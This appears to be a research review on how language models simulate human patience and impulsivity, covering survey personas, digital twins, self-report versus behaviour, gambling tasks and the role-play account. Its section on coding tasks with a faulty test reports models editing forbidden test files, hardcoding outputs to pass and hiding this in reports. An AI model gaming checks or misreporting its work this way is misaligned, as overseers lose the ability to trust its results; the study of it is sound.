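In all eight sets of answers, simulated people with better maths skills were more patient, as real people are, but the effect was roughly six to ten times the human one. The marshmallow personas showed a similar exaggeration. This is likely because real people differ in patience for many reasons unrelated to maths, while a model has only the prompt to work from, so each fact in it has too much influence. Only three of the eight sets got the direction of the gender difference right.

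The models did better on age. Among real people, patience rose with age in younger adults and fell with age in older ones, and seven of the eight sets reproduced this curve. The impatient older characters in the marshmallow experiments therefore have some basis in survey data. Bagaïni and colleagues found almost no overall relation between age and discounting, but a curve that rises and then falls can produce a correlation near zero.

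The simulated people also varied less than real people. On average, a model produced 42% as many distinct patience scores as the real respondents in the same country, the highest figure for any of the six preferences. For altruism, the figure was 10%. Counting distinct scores is a crude measure of spread, and the original survey filled in missing answers with estimates, which added distinct values to the human data. The trust score needed no such estimates because it came from a single question, but the figure for trust was still only 25%.

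A programming error affected GPT-4o-mini's answers in the local languages. When the model rated its willingness to wait at 0, the software treated the answer as missing and repeated the question until the model gave another number. This removed the most impatient self-ratings from one of the eight sets, but it can't explain the lack of variety in the other seven.

### Countries and languages

Real people in richer countries are on average much more patient, with a correlation of 0.63 between patience and income. Simulated respondents that ranked countries correctly by patience would show nearly the same correlation. Only GPT-4o and the English version of GPT-4o-mini showed a clear positive correlation, and in both it was less than half as strong as in real people. GPT-3.5 Turbo showed a clear negative correlation.

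The researchers checked 13 published findings on how patience relates to national characteristics, such as latitude, education and the strength of family ties. They counted a finding as reproduced if the correlation had the right sign and was statistically significant. Across the eight sets of answers, 17 of 104 checks met both criteria.

Country information may even have made the predictions worse. The relation between predicted and real patience was slightly stronger among people in the same country (0.09) than among all respondents together (0.07). If the models had correctly predicted which countries were more patient, pooling the countries would have strengthened the relation. This is a serious problem for using simulated respondents in places where surveys are scarce. Across all six preferences, the models matched people slightly better in richer countries, with a correlation about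 0.02 higher where income per person was ten times as high.

GPT-4o-mini reproduced seven of the 35 country-level findings about all six preferences when it answered in English, but only one when it answered in the local languages. Language is not the only possible cause of this difference, because the programming error affected only the local-language version and machine translation may also have made the questions less clear.

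Goli and Singh tested language more directly by giving GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 the same choices in 22 languages, with no country or person in the prompt. They were interested in how a language marks the future. A German speaker can say "Ich gehe morgen ins Kino", literally "I go to the cinema tomorrow", while English usually requires "will" or "going to". Some researchers have found that speakers of languages with weak future marking, like German and Mandarin, save more and plan further ahead.

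GPT-4 was indeed slightly more patient in the ten languages with weak marking. Its yearly discount rate ranged from 1.72 to 1.95 in those languages and from 1.95 to 2.21 in the other twelve. At the midpoints of these ranges, 1,000 tokens in a year are worth about 353 tokens now in the weak-marking languages and 325 in the others. When GPT-4 reasoned before answering, the difference was less certain because the ranges overlapped (1.21 to 1.37 and 1.30 to 1.47).

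Individual languages differed from one another far more than the two groups did. GPT-4 chose the later reward 29% of the time in Malay, which marks the future weakly, and 5% in Russian, which marks it strongly. One or two languages with such extreme rates can noticeably shift a group's average. The languages' ranking also changed considerably between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and again when GPT-4 wrote out its reasoning. Goli and Singh call the disagreement between the two models concerning, since a real difference between speakers should not depend on which model a researcher uses.

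The check with real currencies doesn't support the pattern either. GPT-4's discount rate was 1.29 for kroner in Danish, a weak-marking language, and 1.19 for dollars in English. The difference is within the margin of error and is the opposite of what the pattern predicts.

The virtual survey also included future marking among its 13 findings on patience. It lists a human correlation of −0.33 between patience and weak future marking, the opposite of what Goli and Singh's sources would predict. Either the pattern fails in this survey or the variable is coded in reverse. Either way, none of the eight sets of answers reproduced the human correlation. Three showed a positive correlation that met the researchers' lenient standard for significance, and the other five showed little or no correlation.

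Researchers can also train a model to express a country's preferences, such as its level of patience. Gonzalez-Bonorino, Biriukova and Capra (2026), in *Synthetic Cultural Agents from Aggregate Anchors*, did this with Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. They used 658 short scenarios, each with two replies, one expressing more of a given preference and the other less. They trained each country's version of the model to favour the reply expressing more of the preference if the country scored zero or above on it in the Global Preference Survey, and the reply expressing less if it scored below zero.

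For trust, the effect of training carried over to new questions that never named the country. Across 16 countries, the models' trust scores had a rank correlation of 0.74 with the survey scores used for training. It remained unresolved whether the models' answers to the new questions matched those of people in those countries. Results for the other preferences were weak or inconsistent, and the patience test was poor because its two questions were about the importance of work and satisfaction with household finances. The method also discards the size of each score, so models get the same training on patience for a slightly patient country as for a very patient one.

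### Personas built from a person's own answers

If a few demographic facts don't describe a person well enough, adding more detail might help. *From Demographics to Survey Anchors* (Garzón, Baron and colleagues, 2026) compared two kinds of persona for the same people, who were over 50 and lived in France, Germany or Spain. One had seven facts, including age, income and education. The other also had about 175 of the person's answers to a long survey on health, work and money. The model, Qwen 3 14B, had to predict an answer that the researchers had removed.

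Two of the questions bear on patience: which time period mattered most to the person when planning saving and spending, and how likely the person was to work full time after 63. For comparison, the researchers trained a random forest, a standard statistical method, on other people's answers to each question.

| Question and measure | Seven facts | About 175 answers | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|
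| Planning period: score for individuals (1 is perfect) | 0.22 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Planning period: mismatch in spread (0 is perfect) | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| Work after 63: correlation for individuals | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.44 |
| Work after 63: mismatch in spread (0 is perfect) | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.60 |

The mismatch is the share of simulated answers that would have to change for the simulated group to match the real one. For the answers about planning, it was 41% with seven facts and 28% with the fuller personas. The fuller personas therefore made the group more realistic, but predictions for individuals stayed poor. On work after 63, the random forest predicted individuals best but had the least realistic spread of answers, so accuracy for individuals is weak evidence of realism for the group, and vice versa.

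The low scores on the planning question don't necessarily reflect a weakness in the language model. The random forest was trained on other people's answers to that question and still did no better, which suggests that even 175 answers about someone's life contain little information about how far ahead they plan. Garzón and colleagues also left closely related questions in the prompt, so a model given less information about the person would probably do worse.

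Both kinds of persona placed people closer to the middle than they really were, as in the squeezed simulation. They were also too good at arithmetic. When asked how much €2,000 would become after two years at 10% interest, the demographic personas gave the correct answer, €2,420, almost every time, while many real respondents made mistakes or didn't know. This matters for patience, since some people may turn down a later reward partly because they underestimate how generous it is. A simulated person who calculates perfectly would never make that mistake.

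The most detailed personas are digital twins, which simulate one particular person from a long record of that person's answers. Much of this work uses *Twin-2K-500* (2025), a dataset in which 2,058 Americans answered 500 questions over four rounds, taking nearly two and a half hours on average. The last round repeated some earlier tasks to show how consistent people's answers were. According to *Synthetic Personalities* (2026), 34 of the questions test economic preferences. The twins are usually judged on other, held-out questions, of which *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) counts 88 in 17 tasks.

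*When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) reports that the original twins were 71.7% accurate, which is about 88% of the accuracy with which people's own earlier answers predicted their later ones. It also reports that agents built from interviews and surveys reached 86% on a similar measure.

Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, found nearly the same accuracy with newer models, between 68% and 72%. But when they compared people's answers with their twins' answers on each question, most correlations across people were below 0.30. For about half of the tasks, the correlation was no higher than random answers could produce. A twin can be fairly accurate by giving the answer most people give, like the identical simulation, while revealing almost nothing about how its person differs from others.

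The twins were also less prone to errors of judgment than the real participants. Zhang and Ma looked for 16 effects that had appeared in the real participants, such as being swayed by how a choice is worded. Most models reproduced between five and seven, though DeepSeek V4-Flash reproduced 11. In a vaccine scenario, about 45% of people typically refuse, while the five models with reported rates refused between 0.2% and 9.4% of the time. Most of these tasks don't involve waiting for rewards, but they are relevant to impulsivity because impulsive choices also often depart from what careful calculation would recommend.

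Digital twins sometimes give more extreme answers than the people they simulate, as they did on income redistribution in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025). Researchers therefore can't correct a simulation by moving every answer further from the average.

The choice of information matters more than the amount. When Zhang and Ma had digital twins predict personality scores, giving them a selection of the person's relevant answers worked nearly as well as giving them everything known about the person, and giving them only demographic facts worked less well. For patience, the useful answers would probably be about spending habits and acting without forethought, which accounted for most of the link with money choices in Burghoorn and colleagues' Dutch sample.

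### Whether simulated people answer the same way twice

The virtual survey's country averages were stable. When the researchers split each country's respondents into random halves and compared the averages, the consistency was 0.99 for the models and 0.98 for people. The models' errors about countries were therefore consistent, and simulating more respondents would not have corrected them.

In *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation*, Bang, Kim and Min (2026) tested how consistent each simulated person's political opinions were, using Qwen3.8-27B, Gemma 4 and GPT-6.1-Sol. Personas given an age, gender, race, education, party and ideology followed party lines too closely. Their answers on unrelated issues were 1.6 to 4.6 times as strongly correlated as real people's. This was most pronounced in GPT-6.1-Sol, whose personas within a party varied less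 than half as much as real party members. GPT-6.1-Sol answered all the questions at once, which may have made its answers more consistent, but there is no sign in its results that stronger models solve the problem.

Researchers often try to add variety by raising the randomness of the output, writing a life story for each persona, or telling the model that people hold mixed views. Bang and colleagues found that these methods mainly made each persona less consistent. With Qwen, the agreement between two answers from the same persona fell to between 33% and 59% of the level for real people asked ten days apart. The simulated group looked more varied, but much of that variety was noise. A simulation of patience could have the same problem. Random answers to the Kirby questionnaire would produce some very high discount rates, but the same personas would not reliably show them on a second test.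 Real people's rates are fairly stable from one year to the next.

Bang and colleagues' own method gives each persona lasting characteristics, such as how closely it follows politics and where it departs from its party. With Qwen, this brought consistency to 95% of the human level and made the relations between opinions more realistic. However, the researchers drew these characteristics at random, without using the real person's answers, so they could not match unusual views to the people who held them. A similar method for patience would assign each simulated person a discount rate from human data, as Zuo and colleagues did for groups of drug users. That could give a simulated population the right spread of patience, but because the researcher would have supplied the spread, it would not be evidence that the model had learned how human patience varies.

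## Whether stated patience predicts what a model does

In the Kirby questionnaire, the work dilemmas and the survey questions, a model picks an option in words, and its choice has no consequences. A model could choose to wait on all 27 Kirby items and still take an improper shortcut during a job. To find out whether its answers predict its actions, researchers have to measure both in the same model.

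### How well people's self-reports predict their behaviour

People's descriptions of their self-control barely predict how well they do on laboratory tests of it. *Interference scores have inadequate concurrent and convergent validity* describes Duckworth and Kern's review of 282 samples, in which self-reports correlated at between −0.02 and 0.18 with tasks such as stopping a movement on a signal. Even at 0.18, self-reports account for only about 3% of the variation in task scores.

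Tests of waiting match people's self-reports no better. In *Decomposing Self-Control*, the 24 participants who put off a reward described themselves as no more self-controlled than the 62 who did not. A task the researchers built to include boredom, temptation and distraction correlated with self-reports at only 0.19.

Careless answering is unlikely to be the main reason that people's answers to self-control questionnaires correlate weakly with their behavior on laboratory tests. In *Autism Traits Predict Self-reported Executive Functioning Deficits in Everyday Life*, most of the self-control questionnaires agreed closely with one another, but three of the five had no correlation as large as 0.09 with any laboratory test. People report on a questionnaire what they usually do, while a task records a few minutes of one activity. So a weak link between what a language model says and what it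 does would not, by itself, distinguish it from people.

### Models that describe themselves as self-controlled

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave 12 models the Self-Regulation Questionnaire, a human test of self-control and goal-directed behaviour, and a questionnaire on the Big Five personality traits (openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism). All 12 models had been further trained to act as assistants. The researchers could compare six of them with versions from before this training, and found that it made the self-regulation scores 45% less variable.

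The same models then did tasks that measured:

- risk-taking, by how many of 32 cards they would turn over when good cards earned points and bad cards lost them
- stereotyping, by how they paired words with social groups
- honesty, by whether their confidence matched their accuracy and stayed the same on a second look
- sycophancy, by whether they changed their answer to a moral dilemma after a user disagreed

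None of these tasks involves waiting for a reward. The card game comes closest to measuring impulsivity, since people with better self-regulation usually take fewer risks.

About 24% of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Chance alone would make only about 5% significant at the usual threshold, so the self-reports had some relation to behaviour. But only 52% of the significant links pointed in the direction that research on people would predict, close to the 50% expected by chance, so a high score did not reliably predict whether a model would show more or less of a behaviour. Only Qwen3-235B did clearly better than chance, with 82% of its links in the human direction.

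One weakness of the design is that the differences within each model came only from small changes in the general prompt, the randomness setting and chance, whereas human studies compare different people. If a model has one steady level of self-regulation, its scores hardly vary, so they can't predict much even if the model describes itself accurately.

Han and colleagues tested persona prompts, which should produce larger differences. They told the models that they had strong self-regulation, using three styles of prompt, and then checked whether they could identify the persona runs from the results. They could do so easily from the questionnaire answers, but not from the number of cards the models turned over, whichever style of prompt they used. An agreeable persona likewise changed the models' self-descriptions a great deal but their sycophancy only slightly and inconsistently.

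The marshmallow personas, by contrast, had greatly changed the models' choices. Someone who craves sweets would obviously eat the marshmallow, but it is much less obvious how many cards a self-controlled person would turn over. Questionnaire items are also worded much like persona prompts, so a model can answer them by repeating what it has just read. None of the models tested was a reasoning model, so the result may not apply to models that reason before deciding.

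### Asking about one specific behaviour

Broad traits predict particular acts poorly in people too, with correlations that rarely exceed 0.20. People's intentions about a specific act predict that act better, with a correlation of about 0.47. In *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) therefore asked 11 models about the specific behaviour to be measured, for example whether the model intended to turn over cards carefully in the game that followed.

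| Behaviour | Correlation with self-report, same conversation | Correlation with self-report, separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Risk-taking in the card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Honesty about confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 |

Within one conversation, the average correlation for these tasks was 0.40, close to the human figure. Correlations for the Big Five traits were no higher than 0.07. But in separate conversations, nine of the 11 models no longer showed a positive link overall.

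The sycophancy results suggest why. The models described themselves similarly in both settings, with a correlation of 0.59, but their behaviour in one setting was unrelated to their behaviour in the other. The questionnaire apparently changed how they acted while it was still in the conversation. Predicting how a model will behave at work requires the figures from separate conversations, because the model will not have just filled in a questionnaire about the job.

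Personas did not restore a reliable link between self-descriptions and behavior in any of the nine models. The 30 character descriptions that Kocielnik and colleagues used mostly made the self-descriptions steadier between conversations.

*ActTraitBench* (Yang, Miao and colleagues, 2026) compared 14 models with people on the same short scenarios. Each respondent gave a number from 0 to 99, such as how much extra they would pay for something, and then explained it. GPT-5.4 converted these answers into trait scores from 1 to 5. The researchers kept only scenarios in which people's decisions correlated with their questionnaire answers. The correlations for the two conscientiousness scenarios were 0.54 and 0.41.

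| Who answered | Conscientiousness in the questionnaire | Conscientiousness in decisions |
|---|---|---|
| People | 3.2 | 3.0 |
| Average of the 14 models | 4.0 | 3.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.9 | 2.6 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 4.8 | 3.5 |
| GLM-5 | 5.0 | 3.8 |

All 14 models scored higher on the questionnaire than in their decisions. The gap for people is small partly because the researchers adjusted the decision scores to fit the human questionnaire scores, so comparing the models with people on each measure separately is more informative. The models described themselves as much more conscientious than the average person, but on average they acted only slightly more so.

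When Yang and colleagues assigned personas with high or low levels of a trait, 12 of the 14 models matched the assigned level better in the questionnaire than in their decisions. This gap between questionnaire and decisions shrank in 12 of 13 models, by 21% on average, when the model first had to list its traits, identify which ones mattered in the situation and plan a consistent action. In a comparison on seven models, a reminder of the persona alone produced about four fifths of the improvement. Part of the problem may be that a persona has little influence on a decision unless the model is reminded of it.

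Another experiment fits this explanation. In *Personality-Driven Decision-Making in LLM-Based Autonomous Agents* (Newsham and Prince, 2025), a model worked through 500 daily schedules, choosing each time between jobs such as answering emails and breaks such as lunch. The prompt restated the model's personality before every choice, and the order of the tasks varied in line with the assigned traits. But the model had to finish everything on the list, so it could postpone work but not abandon it.

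### Coding tasks with a faulty test

After their dilemmas, Ozer and Nti ran a second study in which models could actually take a shortcut. They wrote 20 small programming tasks, each with a specification (a description of what the program should do) and five automatic tests, one of which contradicted the specification. For instance, one program had to recognise palindromes while ignoring case and punctuation, but a test required it to reject "A man, a plan, a canal: Panama".

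No correct program could pass all five tests, because one was faulty. Under the prompt, the model had to follow the specification and could not change the test file, and the task would be accepted when all the tests passed. A model counted as cheating if it edited the tests or wrote its program to satisfy the faulty one. The main run had five models and 600 episodes, and Ozer and Nti later added Gemini and Kimi.

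| Model | Did pressure raise k in a new conversation? | Shortcuts chosen in 200 dilemmas | Coding episodes with cheating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Yes | None | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | No | None | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | No | None | 86% |
| Kimi K3 | No | None | 69% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | Yes | 2 | 100% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Yes | Many | 65% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | Yes | Many | 69% |

Neither kind of answer predicted the cheating. Claude Sonnet never cheated and GPT-5.6 nearly always did, although they had given the same kinds of answers in both earlier tests. GPT-5.6 also cheated more often than DeepSeek and Qwen, which had endorsed many shortcuts. Across the five original models and three levels of pressure, stated willingness and cheating correlated at 0.30, which is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. With all seven models, the correlation was 0.08.

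The dilemmas presented an honest option alongside a shortcut, whereas in the coding tasks the model had to find the conflict itself. But failure to notice the conflict can't explain the difference in results, because the model's reasoning identified the contradiction in 97% of the episodes with cheating. In 34% of them, it described its own solution as a hack, hardcoding or cheating.

The models differed more in what they told the user. Kimi clearly explained the conflict in 70 of the 83 episodes in which it cheated, and Gemini did so in none of its 120. GPT-5.6 once described a wrong temperature it had built into a program as a "calibration expectation", and added that all five tests passed.

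Ozer and Nti preregistered the predictions that models would cheat more under pressure, either from repeated failure and criticism or from a threat of shutdown, and less when the prompt said that a human auditor would review every file change. The odds of cheating were 76% higher under pressure and 40% lower with the auditor note. Neither difference was statistically significant after a correction for testing several predictions (p = 0.093 for both), so the study did not support either prediction.

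Later, unregistered analyses found large differences that were not visible in the averages. Among the three original models that cheated, repeated failure raised the cheating rate from 68% to 86%, while the shutdown threat left it at 67%. The auditor note cut cheating from 97% to 75% in GPT-5.6 and from 95% to 43% in Kimi. It had no clear effect on DeepSeek or Qwen, even though those two models had most often mentioned getting caught when they refused shortcuts in the dilemmas.

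### Why low self-control is a doubtful explanation

The original prompt told the models to follow the specification and pass the tests, but not which took priority. Ozer and Nti then ran 280 more episodes with all seven models, adding the instruction "If a test contradicts the specification, the specification takes priority". The new prompt also told the models to leave the faulty test failing and explain why. No model cheated in these episodes, whether or not the prompt described repeated failure. In the matching original episodes, the five models that cheated did so 88% of the time.

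By default, the two Claude models put the specification first and the others put the tests first. The models' behavior changed completely once they were told which aim came first. Ozer and Nti conclude that the models had been able to comply all along and had differed in how they resolved an unclear instruction. A dieter who can't resist cake is different, because the dieter already knows that the diet should come first and a reminder will rarely help.

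The cheating also looked planned, unlike an answer that a person blurts out on impulse. In one episode, GPT-5.6 considered returning a specially made number that would equal 212 but appear as 210, and wrote that this "feels like cheating". In another, it considered whether the grader would notice a special case.

But an unclear instruction doesn't excuse all of the models' behavior. Qwen and DeepSeek edited the test file in 27 episodes, although the prompt had clearly forbidden it, and in many reports the models hid what they had done. The added instruction also let the models report a conflict as an acceptable outcome, which took away most of the reason to cheat. The 280 episodes therefore show that the models follow a clear rule when they have little to gain by breaking it. To test their self-control, researchers would have to state the rule just as clearly but reject the work of any model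 that left a test failing.

### Slot machines and the decision to stop

Gambling comes closer to impulsive action, because the player has to decide after every loss whether to stop. In *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, six models started with $100 at a slot machine that paid three times the bet 30% of the time. Players lost an average of ten cents for every dollar they bet, so the best strategy was not to play. The prompt placed the model in a casino but gave it no personality, age or history.

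In half of the games every bet was $10, and in the other half the model chose its bet, from $5 to $100. Each percentage comes from 1,600 games.

| Model | Bankrupt with $10 bets | Bankrupt when choosing its bets |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 6% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 21% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3% | 48% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.4% | 72% |

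Larger bets use up money faster, which could explain the difference without any loss of control. The researchers therefore compared games in which models had to bet the maximum with games in which they could bet any amount up to it. Averaged over three models, those that could choose their bets still went bankrupt more often at every maximum, by 7 to 45 percentage points. Some of this gap arose because the models often declined to play when the fixed bet was large. But Gemini played every game at the $70 maximum under both rules, and it went bankrupt in 62% of games when it could choose its bets and 20% when it had to bet $70.

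In a further test, Llama went bankrupt in 2% of games when the rules set a $70 bet, 5% when it picked one bet and had to keep it, and 85% when it could pick a new bet every round. It usually stopped after its first loss when the rules set the bet, but played about 16 rounds when it could change the bet. This resembles loss chasing in people, though the option of a smaller bet may also make another round seem more reasonable.

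The same paper directly compares a stated plan with later behaviour. In an investment game where every gamble also lost money on average, some prompts asked the model to set its own target. The models raised their stated target in 25% to 37% of these games, even though the prompt showed them their previous target each round. They also went bankrupt in about 36% of games with a target prompt, compared with 19% without one.

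As in the coding tasks, instructions made a difference. Telling the models to maximise their expected winnings narrowed the gap between fixed and chosen bets. Stating the odds and the payout helped less, lowering bankruptcy by about 5 to 8 percentage points among prompts of similar complexity. The researchers use "addiction-like" only as a description of behaviour. No people played these games, so we can't tell from the bankruptcy rates whether the models gamble more recklessly than people would.

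Dubedy's slot-machine experiment did use personas, and it recorded GPT-4.1's risk rating for each bet. When playing the poor character, the model bet less in rounds that it rated as riskier, with a correlation of −0.41. A cautious gambler would do the same, and so would one who was running out of money, though Dubedy calls the pattern inconsistent. The model's choice to keep playing is harder to reconcile with its ratings. GPT-4.1 rated the risk at 63 out of 100 on average and still played all 50 rounds in at least half of the poor character's sessions, though its prompt had told it to take calculated risks.

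## The explanation that models are playing a part

When GPT-4.1 played the poor gambler, it rated its bets as fairly risky but kept betting. On the role-play account, the ratings and the bets are consistent because both were part of its portrayal of a poor gambler. Likewise, the small Qwen model took $20 today over $400 in a week when it played a heroin user. On this account, it could make that choice because it had learned how people write about heroin users, without having any craving of its own.

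### Where the account comes from

*Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds, 2023) describes chatbots as playing a part. Before a conversation starts, the network usually receives a short hidden text that describes the character who will answer and gives some sample lines. The network continues this text as it would any other, so the most likely reply is one that fits the description.

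Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of 20 questions. A person picks an object and sticks to it, but a chatbot gives answers that fit its earlier ones without having picked an object. If the player gives up, asks for the object and then regenerates the reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that also fits all its answers. Shanahan and colleagues think characters work the same way, with the network keeping a range of possible characters that narrows as the conversation goes on. A researcher could test this on an impulsive persona by asking why it needs the $20 today and regenerating the reply. If the character owes rent in one version and wants to buy drugs in another, the choice was not based on a settled need.

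*Janus Simulators* summarises a related view from an influential 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer Janus, who called such networks simulators. In this view, the network determines how a text unfolds, following the rules of its genre, much as physical laws determine how events unfold. In one of Janus's examples, a user got a dumb answer to a question, then a smart one after asking how a super-smart AI would answer it, because the network was completing a different text each time.

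Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, applied the idea to finished assistants such as Anthropic's Claude. They propose that a network learns to simulate many characters from human text, and that later training selects and refines one of them, the assistant. One piece of evidence is that models trained to write insecure code began to express a wish to harm people, which the training examples had never mentioned. This did not happen when the users in the examples explicitly asked for insecure code. Someone who adds flaws to a program on request is following instructions, but doing so unasked probably indicates malice. The training seems to have changed the assistant's character as well as how it wrote code.

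### The argument step by step

Applied to impulsivity, the argument runs as follows:

1. Training on human text rewards a network for predicting what each kind of writer or character would say next.
2. A persona prompt leads the network to predict one kind of character.
3. In the text it learned from, small children, people with addictions and people under stress usually choose impulsively.
4. The network therefore gives impulsive answers in those roles, whether or not it has any preference about waiting.

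If this explanation is right, the answers show how people write about such characters. They give no reason to think the model has cravings, though they don't prove it has none.

The claim about training can safely be made about a base model, a network that has only learned to continue text. But the models in the persona experiments had further training as assistants, and Shanahan and colleagues limit their argument to base models because they find the effect of further training unclear. Marks and colleagues argue that much of the original predictor remains after it. When they asked Claude Opus 4.6 for a poem about cats without the usual chat formatting, it treated the request as part of a computer file and wrote the rest of the file. They also mention contrary evidence, including small models that seemed to gain new abilities from training on hard chess puzzles, and they expect that their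 argument may weaken as developers do more further training.

*Why Simulator AIs Want to Be Active Inference AIs*, a reply to Janus, questions whether training a model to predict text produces only a predictor. People publish text that models have written, and later models learn from it. Training may then favour computations that make the world's writing more like their own output, which is a little like pursuing a goal. But this would take more than one round of training, and it wouldn't give a model any use for $20 today.

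*Stable Personas* (Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence that a persona prompt selects a character. The researchers told seven models that they had high, moderate or low levels of ADHD symptoms, which include impulsivity. Each model filled in a 12-item questionnaire and wrote about a workday. Three models then rated the stories on the same scale as the questionnaire, from 0 to 36, without seeing the persona prompt. On a sample of 20 stories, their ratings agreed closely with those of five psychologists.

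| Assigned level of symptoms | Model's rating of itself | Observers' rating of its story |
|---|---|---|
| High | 29.0 | 20.0 |
| Moderate | 18.5 | 15.6 |
| Low | 1.2 | 0.4 |
| None assigned | 14.7 | 2.2 |

The assigned character accounted for about 90% of the variation in both ratings, while the choice of model and the wording of the prompt made very little difference. This is partly because the prompts described the symptoms that the questionnaire covers. More surprisingly, the last row shows that models without a character gave themselves nearly moderate symptoms but wrote stories that showed almost none, so their self-ratings can't have been simple reports of how they behave.

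The claim about what the training text contains is the least secure, because none of the persona experiments measured how often that text shows heroin users or older people as impatient. The heroin user played by Qwen talked about recovery, which suggests that writing about addiction can push a model toward patient choices as well as impulsive ones. Without an independent measure of the text, a supporter of the role-play account could explain any answer by pointing to some text that resembles it. Researchers could address this by having a base model continue many stories about heroin users and counting the impulsive choices before they test the assistant version.

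### Predictions that could fail

If models build their portrayals from text, their answers should follow stereotypes wherever these differ from data on real people. The portrayal of older people as impatient fits this prediction, since real older people are on average about as patient as everyone else. However, most of the models in the virtual version of the Global Preference Survey reproduced the way human patience changes with age, so models don't always follow the stereotype.

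If models are playing a part, they should also exaggerate, because a writer who mentions that a character is four years old usually means it to matter. The simulated survey respondents did exaggerate the link between maths skill and patience. Gui and Toubia (2023), in *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, also describe a comparison with 70 American experiments, where GPT-4's predictions correlated at 0.85 with the real effects but were systematically too large. But Garzón and colleagues found that personas with only seven facts drifted towards the average answer. Both results fit a narrower prediction, that models exaggerate the differences a prompt mentions and flatten the ones it leaves out. Even this prediction fails for the heroin user played by Qwen, who was more patient on the standard questionnaire than Kirby's controls.

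The genre of the text should matter too. A model should play the same heroin user as more reckless in a crime novel than in a clinic leaflet. The talk of recovery may reflect such an effect, but the persona experiments never varied the genre while keeping the character fixed, so this prediction is largely untested.

Finally, if models are playing a part, their impatience should disappear when the prompt doesn't describe a character. It did in the marshmallow experiments, where models almost always waited when the prompt gave no age or appetite. This is weaker support than it looks, because a model with its own preferences could also play a character when asked and stop afterwards.

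A more demanding test would be to ask a model, in a separate conversation, to predict what a heroin user in treatment would choose. If persona answers are portrayals, the model's predictions and its answers in character should give nearly the same discount rate. A large gap would mean that taking on the character affects the model's choices in a way that its beliefs about such people don't explain.

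### Recall of published experiments

A model may also know the result of a famous experiment and reproduce it without portraying anyone. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, ran classic psychology experiments in a way that helps detect this. The prompt named the experiment in half of the runs and presented the task as routine in the other half. Bose used both the textbook task and a version with the same structure but invented content.

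In Solomon Asch's conformity experiment, several people who secretly work for the experimenter give the same obviously wrong answer about the length of a line before the real participant answers. In the framing experiment, people choose between a sure outcome and a gamble. They tend to take the sure outcome when it is worded as a gain and to gamble when the same outcome is worded as a loss. The framing effect is the difference between how often they take the sure outcome under the two wordings. The table shows the results for gpt-oss-120B, an open model from OpenAI, with no persona.

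| Version of the task | Conformed to the wrong answer | Framing effect |
|---|---|---|
| Textbook, experiment not named | 0% | 2 points |
| Invented, experiment not named | 0% | 2 points |
| Textbook, experiment named | 83% | 62 points |
| Invented, experiment named | 39% | 79 points |
| People | about 37% | about 50 points |

Llama 3.3 70B showed the clearest sign of recall. When the experiment was named and a prompt described the model as warm and cooperative, it conformed 46% of the time on the textbook lines, but only 4% of the time on invented strings of symbols. A disposition to go along with a group should have carried over better, although comparisons between models are less certain because the symbols were harder for some models than for others.

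The framing effect grew when the content was invented, so the model can't have been repeating a memorised figure. But it may have learned how framing experiments are supposed to turn out and acted out that result in a new setting. Bose also used only one scenario for each version, so the wording could have caused the increase.

Bose did not include a task about waiting for rewards, but researchers could adapt the design. They could keep the discount rate that each Kirby item tests for while replacing the dollars with an invented currency and the questionnaire with an unfamiliar story. If a model playing a heroin user still became less patient, it would probably not be because it had memorised a result from Kirby's study. Ozer and Nti made a smaller change of this kind when they multiplied the sums by 1.3, because they kept the familiar layout.

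### Answers that fit what the questioner wants

A demand effect, in which the model tries to give the answer the questioner seems to want, can produce the same choices as role-play, in which it tries to portray the character faithfully.

Psychologists have worried since the 1960s that people in experiments also play a part, but this may be less of a problem than they feared. *Can Humans Detect AI* (2026) cites a test of more than 12,000 people by Mummolo and Peterson, in which telling participants the hypothesis did not change the experimental effects. Models may be more suggestible. Naming the conformity experiment made gpt-oss-120B, which had never conformed, conform in most cases, and in some answers it stated the correct length and then gave the group's answer. The comparison is loose because naming an experiment differs from stating its hypothesis.

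Researchers often reword the prompt as a control. In *HumanStudy-Bench* (2026), paraphrasing the instructions changed the simulated participants' agreement with human results by at most 8.8 percentage points, while changing how the participants were built shifted it by more than 32. This makes accidents of phrasing an unlikely explanation. But the paraphrases kept the same information, including any hints about how to behave. For example, telling a model "You crave sweets" suggests that it should eat the marshmallow, and rewording the sentence wouldn't remove that suggestion.

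Bose found an extreme case in an experiment that tested whether a persona would be more likely to agree to a costly request from someone who had done them a favour. A persona who valued group harmony always agreed and one who was comfortable disagreeing almost never did, regardless of the favour, so the persona sentence had worked as an instruction to say yes or no.

Separating the two explanations requires a prompt in which the character's likely behavior conflicts with what the researcher expects. For example, the prompt could describe a heroin user and add that the researcher expects heroin users to be unusually patient. A model portraying the character should still mostly take the money today, while a model following the hint should wait. A small shift toward waiting would prove little, because a real heroin user might also want to please the researcher. Bose suggests a related test,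 giving a task the name of the wrong experiment, but has not yet run it.

### Facts that change along with the character

When researchers randomly assign real people to two groups, the groups are alike on average in everything except the treatment. A prompt gives only some facts about a simulated person, so the model fills in the rest, and it may do so differently for each group. A researcher who changes one fact in the prompt may therefore unintentionally change others, which is called confounding.

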